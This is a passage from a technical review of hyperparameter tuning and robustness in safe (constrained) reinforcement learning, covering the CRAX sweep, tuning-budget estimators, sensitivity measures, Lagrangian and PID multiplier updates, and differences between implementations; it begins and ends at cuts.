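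The search itself may not need repeated runs. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, tuned a version of PPO on two simple balancing tasks and found that repeating runs did not lead to settings that performed better across seeds. One possible reason is that single runs let the same budget cover more settings. In the model above, with τ equal to s and a budget of 40 runs, trying 40 settings once each gives an expected real improvement of 1.53 s, compared with 1.38 s for ten settings with four runs each. But the overstatement is also larger, at 1.53 s compared with 0.34 s. A wide search with single runs can therefore find a good setting but give a very bad estimate of its performance, so its performance has to be estimated on the test seeds.

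### Results as a function of the budget

Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected result of the best setting for every budget up to the one actually used. If an experimenter has tried N randomly chosen settings, the estimate for a smaller search of n settings is

Ê[best of n] = Σ_v v · (P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the observed scores v and P̂ is the share of settings at or below, or strictly below, that score. With three settings that scored 10, 20 and 30, the expected best of two is 10 × 1/9 + 20 × 3/9 + 30 × 5/9, or 24.4. The curve needs no runs beyond the search.

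In one example, Dodge and colleagues tried 50 settings each for two classifiers that judge the sentiment of a sentence. Logistic regression, the simpler one, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten settings, and a neural network was better beyond that. Readers can't see this change if a paper reports only the final winner. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and only 10% gave the number of settings tried.

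In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimator is biased and tends to give values that are too low. One reason is that the formula can draw the same setting twice. Without repeats, the best of two in the three-setting example is 20, 30 or 30, which averages 26.7. Tang and colleagues derive an unbiased alternative. Neither version removes the luck in each setting's score, so a curve based on a few noisy runs still overstates how well the winning setting would perform on new seeds.

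| Procedure for ten settings with four runs each | Runs per algorithm and task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Report the winner's tuning result | 40 | none of the corrections below |
| Run the winner on ten test seeds | 50 | removes the winner's luck |
| Two stages, with two added settings and 30 final runs | 78 | removes the luck and checks the range |
| Bootstrap the existing runs | 40 | estimates the luck roughly |
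| Plot the expected best of n settings | 40 | shows whether the ranking depends on the budget |

### The CRAX sweep

Tomilin and colleagues ran the most informative sweep for primal-dual methods so far, because it covers the ordinary PPO settings as well as the safety settings. They took the default PPO settings from Brax, a simulation library whose developers had tuned them for walking and running without constraints. They then changed one hyperparameter at a time, with three seeds per value, on the easiest levels of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach.

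The first part of the sweep varied ordinary settings of PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, with 300 million steps per run. The second part varied the safety settings of these methods and PPOSauté, with 500 million steps per run. The published tables imply 378 runs for the first part and 207 for the second. One 500-million-step PPO run on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the whole sweep would take about four days at that speed. At 20,000 steps per second, the highest speed the team measured for Safety-Gymnasium, it would take four months.

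The next table gives the returns on Point Push and Reacher Reach for the ordinary settings. The entropy coefficient controls how strongly training encourages random actions, and GAE λ controls how much weight later observed rewards get when the algorithm evaluates an action. FOCOPS has no clip setting.

| Setting (Point Push, Reacher Reach) | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
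| Defaults | 25.3, 38.0 | 31.4, 48.8 | 34.0, 28.9 | 50.3, 112.9 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 (default 0.0005) | 10.1, 20.7 | 8.5, 26.0 | 20.9, 61.0 | 49.8, 94.8 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 51.4, 82.3 | 58.4, 59.2 | 60.2, 83.9 | 47.7, 109.0 |
| Entropy coefficient 0 (default 0.005) | 4.7, 11.8 | 4.0, 11.0 | 9.8, 29.4 | 53.5, 22.8 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 | 70.1, 117.3 | 69.7, 110.5 | 74.5, 65.8 | 29.3, 111.5 |
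| Discount 0.95 (default 0.99) | 33.8, 49.8 | 38.3, 34.7 | 39.7, 43.0 | 43.2, 116.8 |
| Discount 0.995 | 14.7, 28.5 | 23.0, 31.2 | 23.4, 21.4 | 48.0, 106.2 |
| GAE λ 0.9 (default 0.95) | 19.9, 42.0 | 27.6, 39.4 | 38.0, 25.3 | 47.3, 116.3 |
| GAE λ 0.99 | 21.3, 46.9 | 30.0, 50.6 | 31.6, 49.0 | 48.4, 112.1 |
| Clip 0.2 (default 0.3) | 74.7, 70.4 | 75.3, 83.8 | 66.7, 90.4 | – |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2, 108.7 | 81.4, 94.6 | 82.1, 116.4 | – |

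Point Goal was much less sensitive, with returns between 26 and 37 for every setting of these four methods in the same part of the sweep.

Costs varied far less than returns. In the ordinary sweep, average costs ranged from 23.3 to 25.5 on Point Goal and from 21.1 to 26.4 on Point Push, compared with 100 and 228 for unconstrained PPO. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS are robust in safety. They say that the three methods stay within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration on the two Point tasks, but their tables contain two clear exceptions, both for PPOPID. Only one of these, K_P = 1 on Point Goal, is above the limit.

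This is good evidence of acceptability in final cost. The limit binds, and the result holds for three methods, even under changes that multiply the return several times over. This is probably because the algorithm compares cost with the limit throughout training and corrects it, but has no target for the return. A cost near the limit is not always feasible, however. On Point Push, 8 of the 31 average costs for these three methods are above 25, seven of them by 0.3 or less. On Reacher Reach, PPOLag without an entropy bonus had a cost of 32.0, and PPOPID with a GAE λ of 0.9 had a cost of 31.4. P3O was less reliable there, with a cost of 32.2 at its defaults and 49.8 at the lowest learning rate.

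The safety settings changed returns less. These are the results on Reacher Reach, with the middle value as the default except where marked:

| Method and safety setting | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag, step size of λ (3 = default, 10, 30) | 56.8, 50.7, 40.6 | 24.0, 22.3, 28.3 |
| PPOPID, K_P (1, 10, 30) | 81.2, 67.9, 40.5 | 25.4, 24.2, 23.2 |
| PPOPID, K_I (0.001, 0.01, 0.1) | 62.4, 67.9, 62.5 | 24.2, 24.2, 24.4 |
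| P3O, initial penalty weight (0.001, 0.01, 0.1) | 66.5, 31.4, 76.5 | 23.4, 25.4, 22.6 |
| P3O, growth factor of the weight (1.05, 1.1, 1.3) | 39.9, 31.4, 67.5 | 30.4, 25.4, 21.1 |
| FOCOPS, temperature (0.5, 1.5, 5) | 123.7, 120.7, 120.8 | 24.3, 24.1, 24.2 |
| FOCOPS, step size of ν (0.3, 1, 3) | 123.2, 120.7, 131.0 | 24.1, 24.1, 24.1 |
| PPOSauté, budget discount (0.95, 0.99, 0.999) | 194.4, 24.8, 34.4 | 102.2, 12.1, 11.4 |
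| PPOSauté, reward on violation (−20, −5, −1 = default) | −135.3, −27.7, 24.8 | 7.9, 8.8, 12.1 |

PPOSauté's budget discount determines whether it stays within the cost limit. At a discount of 0.95, its costs were between 84 and 102 on all three tasks. For the other methods, safety settings changed return by a factor of at most about 2.5, while the entropy coefficient alone changed PPOLag's return on Point Push by a factor of 15.

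### A ranking that the clip decides

With the default clip of 0.3, FOCOPS leads on Point Push with a return of 50, and the three methods that build on PPO score between 25 and 34. Lowering the clip to 0.1 raises all three to between 81 and 82, well above FOCOPS. Three seeds are few for this task, but for all three methods, on both Point Push and Reacher Reach, the return rises when the clip is lowered from 0.3 to 0.2 and again when it is lowered to 0.1. If the clip had no effect and the six results were independent, the chance of seeing this order in all six would be 1 in 46,656.

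A robustness study that varied only the multiplier's settings would have made FOCOPS's lead look robust. In the CRAX safety sweep on Point Push, no step size or gain lifted PPOLag or PPOPID above 40, while FOCOPS scored 53 at its defaults. But that lead depended on a hyperparameter that such a study holds fixed and that FOCOPS does not have.

A little tuning can change which algorithm ranks higher. The next table shows this by applying Dodge and colleagues' formula to the Point Push returns for PPOLag's 11 ordinary settings and FOCOPS's nine. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes settings were sampled at random and the sweep changed one hyperparameter at a time.

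| Settings tried | PPOLag, expected best | FOCOPS, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 69.3 | 51.4 |
| 10 | 77.1 | 52.4 |

FOCOPS is the better choice for someone who can try only one hyperparameter setting, and PPOLag is better for someone who can try two or more. FOCOPS is also less sensitive to hyperparameters in this sweep, so the more robust algorithm is not the one with the higher achievable return.

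FOCOPS improves with tuning too. Reducing its temperature from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its return on Point Push from 53 to 71, in runs of 500 million steps. Three seeds are too few to establish the remaining gap of about ten points. The best clip, learning rate and entropy coefficient for PPOLag on Point Push, and the best temperature for FOCOPS, are all at the edge of their ranges, so the search stopped early by the standard of Patterson and colleagues. The sweep also changed only one hyperparameter at a time, so it does not show how sensitive PPOLag is to the multiplier's step size when the clip is 0.1.

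The clip stays at 0.3 in the main CRAX results. Tomilin and colleagues gave each method its defaults, but shared defaults can suit one method better than another, so their finding that P3O and FOCOPS are the strongest baselines may not hold after tuning.

### What 160,000 training runs add

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied tuning on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets over nearly a million GPU-hours. The algorithms learn from recorded behaviour, through either imitation or offline reinforcement learning. None of them has a cost limit, so the results provide no direct evidence about multipliers, but they show how tuning affects rankings.

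The full search ran 200 trials per algorithm and dataset. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to approach its final order. A search on these tasks can therefore find good settings well before it can compare algorithms reliably. On Atari games, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, although scores continued to rise.

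Omi and colleagues compared their tuned models with the original implementations, which used published or closely matched settings, on 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL overtook BCQ on both of their summary measures. IQL is an offline method that avoids evaluating actions absent from the data, while BCQ is an older method that stays close to the recorded actions.

Omi and colleagues also compared the variation in results between settings with the variation between seeds. Results varied more between settings in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after removing outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar. Extra seeds therefore cannot make up for a search that missed the good settings, but once the search has found them, extra seeds matter as much as the choice of setting. For their own repeated runs, they trained the setting at the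 95th percentile, instead of the top one, with five seeds, which makes it less likely that a setting was chosen because of a lucky score.

### How recent safe reinforcement learning papers tuned

Some recent papers tune their baselines, though with small budgets. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which proposes a method for learning alongside a recovery controller, tunes one hyperparameter for each reimplemented baseline, testing three values around the default for the full length of training on all three environments. On Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, tuning cut one baseline's falls during training by about half, from 4,573 at the default to 2,314 at the best value, compared with 830 for the proposed method. The best value was the highest one tested, so a higher value might have reduced the baseline's falls further, but a nearly threefold gap after tuning is much more convincing than a comparison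 with defaults alone.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) kept the SafePO library's default settings for its ten baselines but changed the cost limit to zero. Its method adds a parameter, the safety bias, which sets how much of the largest possible cost reduction each update must achieve. The paper tested values from 0.6 to 0.9 and used 0.75 on every task. Varying the safety bias within that range traded reward for safety along a nearly straight line. Most baselines fell below that line, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.75.

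The defaults are a more serious concern. SafePO's developers used a cost limit of 25 in their experiments. With a limit of zero, the excess cost can never be negative, so gradient ascent can never lower λ. Wagner and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods become highly sensitive to the initial λ in this case. They would have had to tune the initial λ or the step size to show that the baselines' poor results come from the methods and not the defaults.

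Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) report computing time in unusual detail in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a filter that blocks dangerous actions. They ran PPO-Lagrangian, the comparison method, at what they call standard settings, while several of Dyna-SAuR's settings differ between the two tasks. The final experiments with Dyna-SAuR and its variants took 1,280 of the project's 9,791 GPU-hours. The remainder includes baselines and general development, so it doesn't measure tuning alone, but it shows how much work a figure for the final experiments can leave out. They report at least a hundredfold reduction in failures during training, which is probably too large for unequal tuning to explain. On the walking task, however, Dyna-SAuR and PPO-Lagrangian earned similar returns, and a modest search over PPO's ordinary settings could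 easily change that result.

Reusing published settings is also common. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its baselines' settings from the papers that introduced those baselines, on the grounds that they used the same environments. This saves runs and is reasonable if the original tuning was good, but it leaves the baselines' tuning budgets unknown. Eimer and colleagues recommend reporting where reused settings came from and how they were tuned, and tuning again if that information is missing.

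## One setting for all tasks or a new one for each

Reusing a published setting only works if a setting that suits one task also suits the next. A paper that retunes its method for every task cannot show this. Each score it reports may depend on a setting that is best only for that task, and a reader with a new task does not know which setting is best for it. Equal tuning budgets and fresh test seeds make comparisons between methods fairer, but the scores still measure each method's performance after tuning on the same task.

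### Measuring what retuning contributes

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much a method's performance depends on per-task tuning. They define performance as the average return over the whole of training and average it over many runs, which gives P̄(h, e) for each setting h and task e. These averages are not comparable between tasks. With its best settings, PPO averages about 2,312 on HalfCheetah but only 33 on Swimmer. So they pool the results of all algorithms and settings on a task, find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p₅(e) and p₉₅(e), and compute a normalised score:

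Γ(h, e) = (P̄(h, e) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

The sensitivity Φ is the average score with the best setting for each task, minus the average score with the best shared setting. With E as the set of tasks,

Φ = (1/|E|) Σ_e max_h Γ(h, e) − max_h (1/|E|) Σ_e Γ(h, e)

Here are invented scores for one method with three settings on three tasks:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
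| X | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Best for each task | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best shared setting is Y, so Φ = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A paper that used per-task tuning would report 0.90. Copying the best setting from one of these three tasks to another would give 0.47 on average. Suppose a rival method scores 0.80 with per-task tuning and 0.78 with its best shared setting. Its published score would be 0.10 lower than the first method's, but a user who cannot tune would score 0.08 higher with it.

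Φ depends on which tasks are in the set. Adding a fourth task on which the method scores 1 at every setting lowers Φ in the example from 0.20 to 0.15, although the method has not changed. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding such tasks. A method that fails at every setting also has a Φ close to zero, so they plot Φ against the tuned score instead of reporting it alone.

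A method can also have a low Φ while being very sensitive on every task, provided that one shared setting works well on all of them. In the CRAX sweep by Tomilin and colleagues, PPOLag's return on Point Push ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 across the ordinary PPO settings. Yet a clip of 0.1 gave the best result on Point Push and 93% of the best result on Reacher Reach. If each return is divided by the method's best on that task, retuning PPOLag for each of the two tasks gains only 4% over the best shared setting. For FOCOPS, whose curves are mostly much flatter, the gain is 5%. These figures are rough because each setting was run with three seeds.

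Two methods with the same Φ can also take very different amounts of tuning, because one may have a single hyperparameter that needs retuning and the other a dozen that interact. Adkins and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, which is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be retuned for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the rest left at their values in the best shared setting.

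In the example, the threshold is 95% of 0.90, or 0.855. Suppose that X differs from Y only in the step size of λ, that Z differs from Y in both that step size and the learning rate, and that every other combination is worse than Y on every task. Tuning the step size alone gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.80, which is below the threshold. Tuning both gives an average of 0.90, so the dimensionality is 2.

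### What the measures show for PPO

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants of it on five walking, running and swimming tasks in Brax. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 settings, and trained each setting 200 times per task for 3 million steps. The whole study took more than 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of GPU time. These were the best settings for plain PPO:

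| Task | GAE λ | Entropy coefficient | Step size, policy network | Step size, value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

(The value network is PPO's second network, which predicts future reward.) The five tasks are fairly similar, but no two have the same best setting, and the best entropy coefficient varies by a factor of 100. These differences alone do not prove that retuning matters, because several settings may be almost equally good. Φ therefore compares scores rather than the best settings themselves.

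Each of the six variants normalises either the agent's observations, the targets for the value network, or the advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average. This should make tuning easier, because the right step sizes and entropy coefficient would depend less on the scale of a task's rewards. In the experiments, however, no variant both raised the tuned score and lowered Φ. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and Φ. Compressing the value targets lowered the tuned score. Normalising observations may have reduced Φ slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

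Two of the advantage variants divide by the spread between high and low returns. Their Φ rose by more than their tuned score, so the score of their best shared setting, which is the tuned score minus Φ, must have fallen. These variants would therefore look better than PPO under per-task tuning but worse under one shared setting. The third variant, which standardises advantages within each small batch, gained more in tuned score than in Φ, so it improved on PPO in both comparisons.

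The second measure separates the variants further. Some came close to their full score with three hyperparameters tuned per task, while others improved almost linearly with each additional one. For plain PPO, retuning GAE λ helped most, followed by the entropy coefficient and the value network's step size. The policy network's step size, which people often tune first, came last. This agrees with the table, where the best policy step size is the same on four of the five tasks.

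The 200 runs per setting matter because noise inflates Φ. The first term uses the highest-scoring setting on each task, which may have scored highest by luck. The second uses the setting with the highest average across tasks, and averaging cancels some of that luck. If ten settings are equally good on all of five tasks, the true Φ is zero. With four runs per setting, the expected estimate is 1.54 × 0.5 s × (1 − 1/√5), or about 0.43 s, where s is the standard deviation between seeds on the normalised scale. With 200 runs, it would be only about 0.12 s even for 625 settings. A study that computes Φ from a few runs per setting would therefore report sensitivity even if all the settings were equally good.

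When Adkins and colleagues left out each of the five tasks in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. But the grid was coarse, with steps of a factor of ten for three of the hyperparameters. They also discarded settings at which training diverged in over 10% of runs. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge, so a setting that fails in one run out of twelve looks better than it would to a user. None of the tasks has a cost limit, and using Φ for primal-dual methods would first require a score that accounts for cost as well as return.

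### Carrying a setting to a task it has never met

The experimenter chooses the shared setting in Φ on the same tasks used to score it, an advantage that no real user has. A harder test uses tasks that played no part in the choice. Omi and colleagues ran such a test with six algorithms that learn from recorded data. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of trials from every available task and took the median of each numerical hyperparameter as the new default. They then tried these defaults on 25 tasks that they had left out.

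They normalised scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the data, then averaged the middle half of the scores. The software library's defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and the tuned models 0.93. One setting per algorithm thus recovered half of the benefit of tuning, without any trials on the new task. The 0.93 is an average over the best quarter of trials on each task, rather than the score of the single best trial, so chance probably explains little of the remaining gap of 0.23.

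Omi and colleagues also found why the other half is hard to recover. On any one task, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the association between settings and scores, but on the robotics and navigation tasks these often differed between tasks. For ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at once, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on some tasks the number of actions per prediction mattered more. A sensitivity study on one task can therefore miss the hyperparameter that matters most on another. On Atari games, by contrast, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm.

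Unlike these methods, primal-dual methods have a multiplier. This adds an obstacle to using one setting for all tasks, because the right gains for the multiplier's controller depend on the scale of the costs as well as that of the rewards. Suppose a second task is identical to the first except that its costs and cost limit are κ times as large. The right multiplier is then 1/κ times as large, while the excess cost that drives the controller is κ times as large, so all the gains must be multiplied by 1/κ². For example, if each step in a hazard costs 10 instead of 1 and the limit is 250 instead of 25, the gains must be 100 times smaller. The gradient rescaling of Stooke and colleagues removes both scales from the policy update, but the controller still receives the raw excess cost, so the gains must still be multiplied by 1/κ.

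### A large test of fixed and updated multipliers

The largest study of how the multiplier behaves across tasks exists in two versions. The first, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, October 2025), covers four navigation tasks for the Point robot. The March 2026 revision, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and two cost limits. It compares 25 fixed multipliers with gradient-ascent and PID updates, using ten seeds and 2,480 runs in OmniSafe. Most of these runs used a fixed multiplier λ and can be used for both cost limits, because training with a fixed λ does not depend on the limit d.

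For each task, Spoor and colleagues plot the final return and cost against the fixed multiplier. The best fixed multiplier is where the cost curve crosses the limit. In the revised paper, it depended on both the task and the limit. The team ranks the tasks, from easiest to hardest, as Circle, Goal, Button and Push. In the first version of the paper, the best multiplier rose across the first three tasks but fell on Push, so a task's difficulty does not predict the right value.

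Different reward scales cannot be the whole reason why a fixed multiplier needs retuning between tasks. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Spoor and colleagues had not corrected for reward scale. They named this as a main limitation, since part of the difference between tasks could come from the units of the rewards. For the revision they rescaled the gradients throughout, as Stooke and colleagues had proposed, and the best multiplier still differed between tasks.

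The first version also reports that return rose almost in a straight line with cost on all four tasks, which suggests why results are so sensitive to the value of a fixed multiplier. Suppose the best return available at cost c is 10 + 0.2c, for costs between 0 and 100. The Lagrangian is then 10 + λd + (0.2 − λ)c. It is highest at a cost of 100 when λ = 0.19 and at a cost of zero when λ = 0.21, so almost no fixed value leads to a cost of 25. The change is less abrupt in real training, which stops short of the exact maximum. With an update rule, nobody has to know the value 0.2 in advance, because the rule can move λ up and down around it.

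This may partly explain why gradient ascent did well in the first version. With one step size, 0.035, it matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and earned a higher return on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the higher returns to the multiplier starting near zero, so that the agent first learns to collect reward and only later reduces its cost, whereas a fixed multiplier constrains it from the beginning. The result favours the claim that tasks can share settings, because a user of gradient ascent could have kept the same step size for all four tasks instead of searching for a new fixed multiplier on each.

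Neither of the two update rules was better overall in either version. These are the results from October 2025, averaged over six seeds. The best return is the highest return while the cost was below the limit of 25, and violations are the percentage of time steps with a cost above the limit after training first reached it.

| Task | Gradient ascent: best return | Gradient ascent: violations | PID: best return | PID: violations |
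|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

The PID update made λ much steadier on every task and greatly reduced violations on two of them. It never brought the cost down to the limit on the Goal task. The violation figures somewhat favour slow controllers, because the figures exclude the time before the cost first reaches the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID updates need careful tuning and are not a plug-and-play replacement for gradient ascent.

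The revision also includes a small test of SAC-Lag, which combines a multiplier with an off-policy algorithm. On the Circle task, SAC-Lag's trade-off between return and cost was less favourable than PPO-Lag's and had a different shape. The test used only five seeds, but it tentatively suggests that a multiplier tuned for one algorithm may not suit another, even on the same task.

### What this means for the PID claim

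These results do not refute the claim by Stooke and colleagues that proportional control widens the range of workable K_I values. Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID setting, without a derivative term, and the two K_P values in the 2020 sweep were 2,500 and 10,000 times as large as theirs.

A difference in software could explain such a gap if one package scaled the excess cost before applying the gains. OmniSafe's source code does no such scaling. It subtracts the limit from the average episode cost, smooths the result and multiplies it by K_P. Stooke and colleagues, however, list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their hyperparameters. If the controller received the scaled costs, the gap shrinks by a factor of ten. If the policy update also used them, the gap shrinks by a factor of 100, but even then their gains would be 25 and 100 times as large.

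Other published gains are also far higher than those of Spoor and colleagues. FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, has a default K_P of 0.05. The last column of the table shows what the proportional term contributes to λ when the cost stays 25 above the limit, ignoring any cost scaling.

| Source | K_P | K_I | K_D | Proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, sweep of K_I | 0.25 and 1 | several powers of ten | 0 | 6.25 and 25 |
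| Stooke and colleagues, test with rescaled gradients | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ji and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| FSRL, default | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0025 |

A proportional term of 0.0025 is one fortieth of 0.1, the smallest fixed multiplier in the revision. With rescaled gradients, a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy, so a term of 0.0025 has practically no effect. The integral term grows by the same 0.0025 every epoch and is soon far larger. K_P therefore had almost no effect in the tested range of costs, and Spoor and colleagues in effect compared gradient ascent with another, much slower integral controller.

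Its slowness could explain the failure on Goal. In the first version, Spoor and colleagues spaced their fixed multipliers for this task most closely between 4 and 7.5, presumably because the right value lay there. In Ji and colleagues' results, unconstrained PPO exceeds the limit on the same task by about 23. With K_I = 0.0001, an excess of 23 raises λ by 0.0023 per epoch, so λ would take over 1,700 epochs, or about 35 million steps, to reach 4, and even longer once the excess began to shrink. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.035 and the Adam optimiser, the usual combination, could reach 4 in about 115 epochs. The steady λ of the PID runs may also be due more to the low K_I than to any damping.

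The study thus provides evidence about which rule does better at these settings, but hardly any about how wide a range of gains works. The failure of one PID setting on one task shows that it is not a good shared setting, but it doesn't rule out others, and the Safety-Gymnasium defaults would have been an obvious second candidate. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one configuration and list a systematic study of hyperparameter sensitivity as future work. Testing five values of K_I at each of three K_P values (0, 0.25 and 1), on eight tasks with ten seeds, would take 1,200 runs, less than half as many as they have already done.

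Stooke and colleagues did not look for one pair of gains that works on all four of their tasks. Their sweep suggests that such a pair may exist, since the benefit appeared over a similar range of K_I on each task. However, the four tasks share a simulator and a cost of the same kind, and the range would shift if the cost were measured in a different unit.

### The case for tuning each task

A practitioner usually has only one task. Someone who programs a particular warehouse robot will tune for that robot and cares about the best result a method can reach there. The score of a setting shared across tasks is irrelevant to this user, and a benchmark that requires one would penalise a method for lacking a default that the user would never keep. Adkins and colleagues accept this point. They consider a more sensitive algorithm with a higher peak adequate for someone who wants the highest score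 on a specific benchmark and has the resources for the search.

The argument is sound for the final result, but it depends on the user being able to find the peak. The difficulty of finding it depends more on the number of hyperparameters that need tuning than on Φ. With five values per hyperparameter and four runs per setting, a full grid takes 100 runs for two hyperparameters and 2,500 for four.

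In safe reinforcement learning, the search for hyperparameters can also do harm. Stooke and colleagues describe the goal as avoiding hazards throughout learning, not only at the end. If training happens on a physical machine, every run with a bad setting adds violations, and a method that needs 100 runs to find its best setting may cause more damage during tuning than its final policy prevents. In a simulator, violations do no physical damage and the extra runs only take computing time, so the case for tuning each task is much stronger.

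## The same algorithm in different codebases

A setting that works on several tasks may still fail in another codebase. Most people who try a published method use a library such as OmniSafe or SafePO, whose developers have rebuilt the method from the paper. A robustness claim that holds only in the original code is of little use to them.

### Three ways to repeat a result

The simplest check is to rerun a paper's original code with new seeds on the same tasks. If the new results fall outside the expected range, the original runs were lucky or the paper contains a mistake. A rerun also repeats every bug in the code and every helpful detail that the paper leaves out, so matching results do not show that the method described in the paper produced them.

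Reimplementing the method from its description tests whether the description is enough to reproduce the result. If the new version performs worse, either the reimplementation is faulty or the original depended on something missing from the description. Running the original code on new tasks instead tests how far the result generalises.

Most independent tests of PID updates have changed both the code and the tasks. A success in such a test is strong evidence because the effect has survived both changes, but a failure is hard to interpret. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, for example, PID updates never met the limit on the Goal task, probably because the PID gains were very small, so the failure may not reflect a problem with the method or the task.

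### Lessons from deep reinforcement learning

Henderson and colleagues compared several public implementations of TRPO and of DDPG. They found that implementation details that papers seldom mention could change performance dramatically.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) followed this up for PPO and TRPO. PPO had a reputation for earning more reward than TRPO, its predecessor. But PPO implementations also contained small modifications, such as reward scaling, that the TRPO baselines lacked and that papers described as auxiliary details, if at all. These modifications affected the final reward more than the choice between the two algorithms did, so earlier comparisons of PPO with TRPO had largely measured differences in implementation.

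*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five popular PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, with the same hyperparameters and five runs per game. Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%.

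The three better implementations performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. About three of 56 tests would be significant by chance at the 5% level, and only four of the nine differences remain significant after the simplest correction for that many tests, though those four are very clear. On Atlantis, Baselines scored about 2.1 million and the other two about 0.9 million. Baselines scored higher because it used an older version of the game interface that allowed longer episodes. With the same episode limit, its score fell to 0.85 million. Differences in how the packages clipped and averaged gradients had no such effect.

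Hundal and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study of DDPG hyperparameters on HalfCheetah, using a different implementation. The earlier study had found one best value for each of three hyperparameters. In the new runs, the same batch size was best, but the recommended network did no better than a smaller one, and unscaled rewards did no better than scaled ones. With five runs per value, failing to find an advantage is weaker evidence against the earlier study than finding the opposite result would be. This is still the closest parallel to the problem with robustness claims, because the conclusions that did not hold in the new implementation were about hyperparameters.

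The same problem affects safe reinforcement learning, because PPO-Lag inherits the behaviour of the PPO code beneath it. OmniSafe's developers compared their unconstrained PPO with two general-purpose libraries on the velocity tasks and obtained these average returns:

| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
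| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |

In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues cite this comparison as a reason to trust their code. The comparison shows that OmniSafe's PPO is competitive, but also that results from three implementations of the same algorithm can differ by a factor of seven, as on Swimmer, and that no library leads on every task. Tianshou, one of the two weak implementations on Atari, leads on HalfCheetah. The gaps on HalfCheetah are less certain than those on Swimmer because the standard deviations on HalfCheetah are above 1,500.

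### Choices that the name PPO-Lag leaves open

PPO-Lag leaves more choices open than PPO does. The table compares four packages, and a dash means that the package's paper or documentation page does not specify the choice. The first column describes the code of Stooke and colleagues, the second and third come from the SafePO and OmniSafe documentation, and the fourth comes from the settings that Tomilin and colleagues list for CRAX.

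| Choice | 2020 PID code | SafePO | OmniSafe | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser for λ | plain steps | Adam | user's choice | – |
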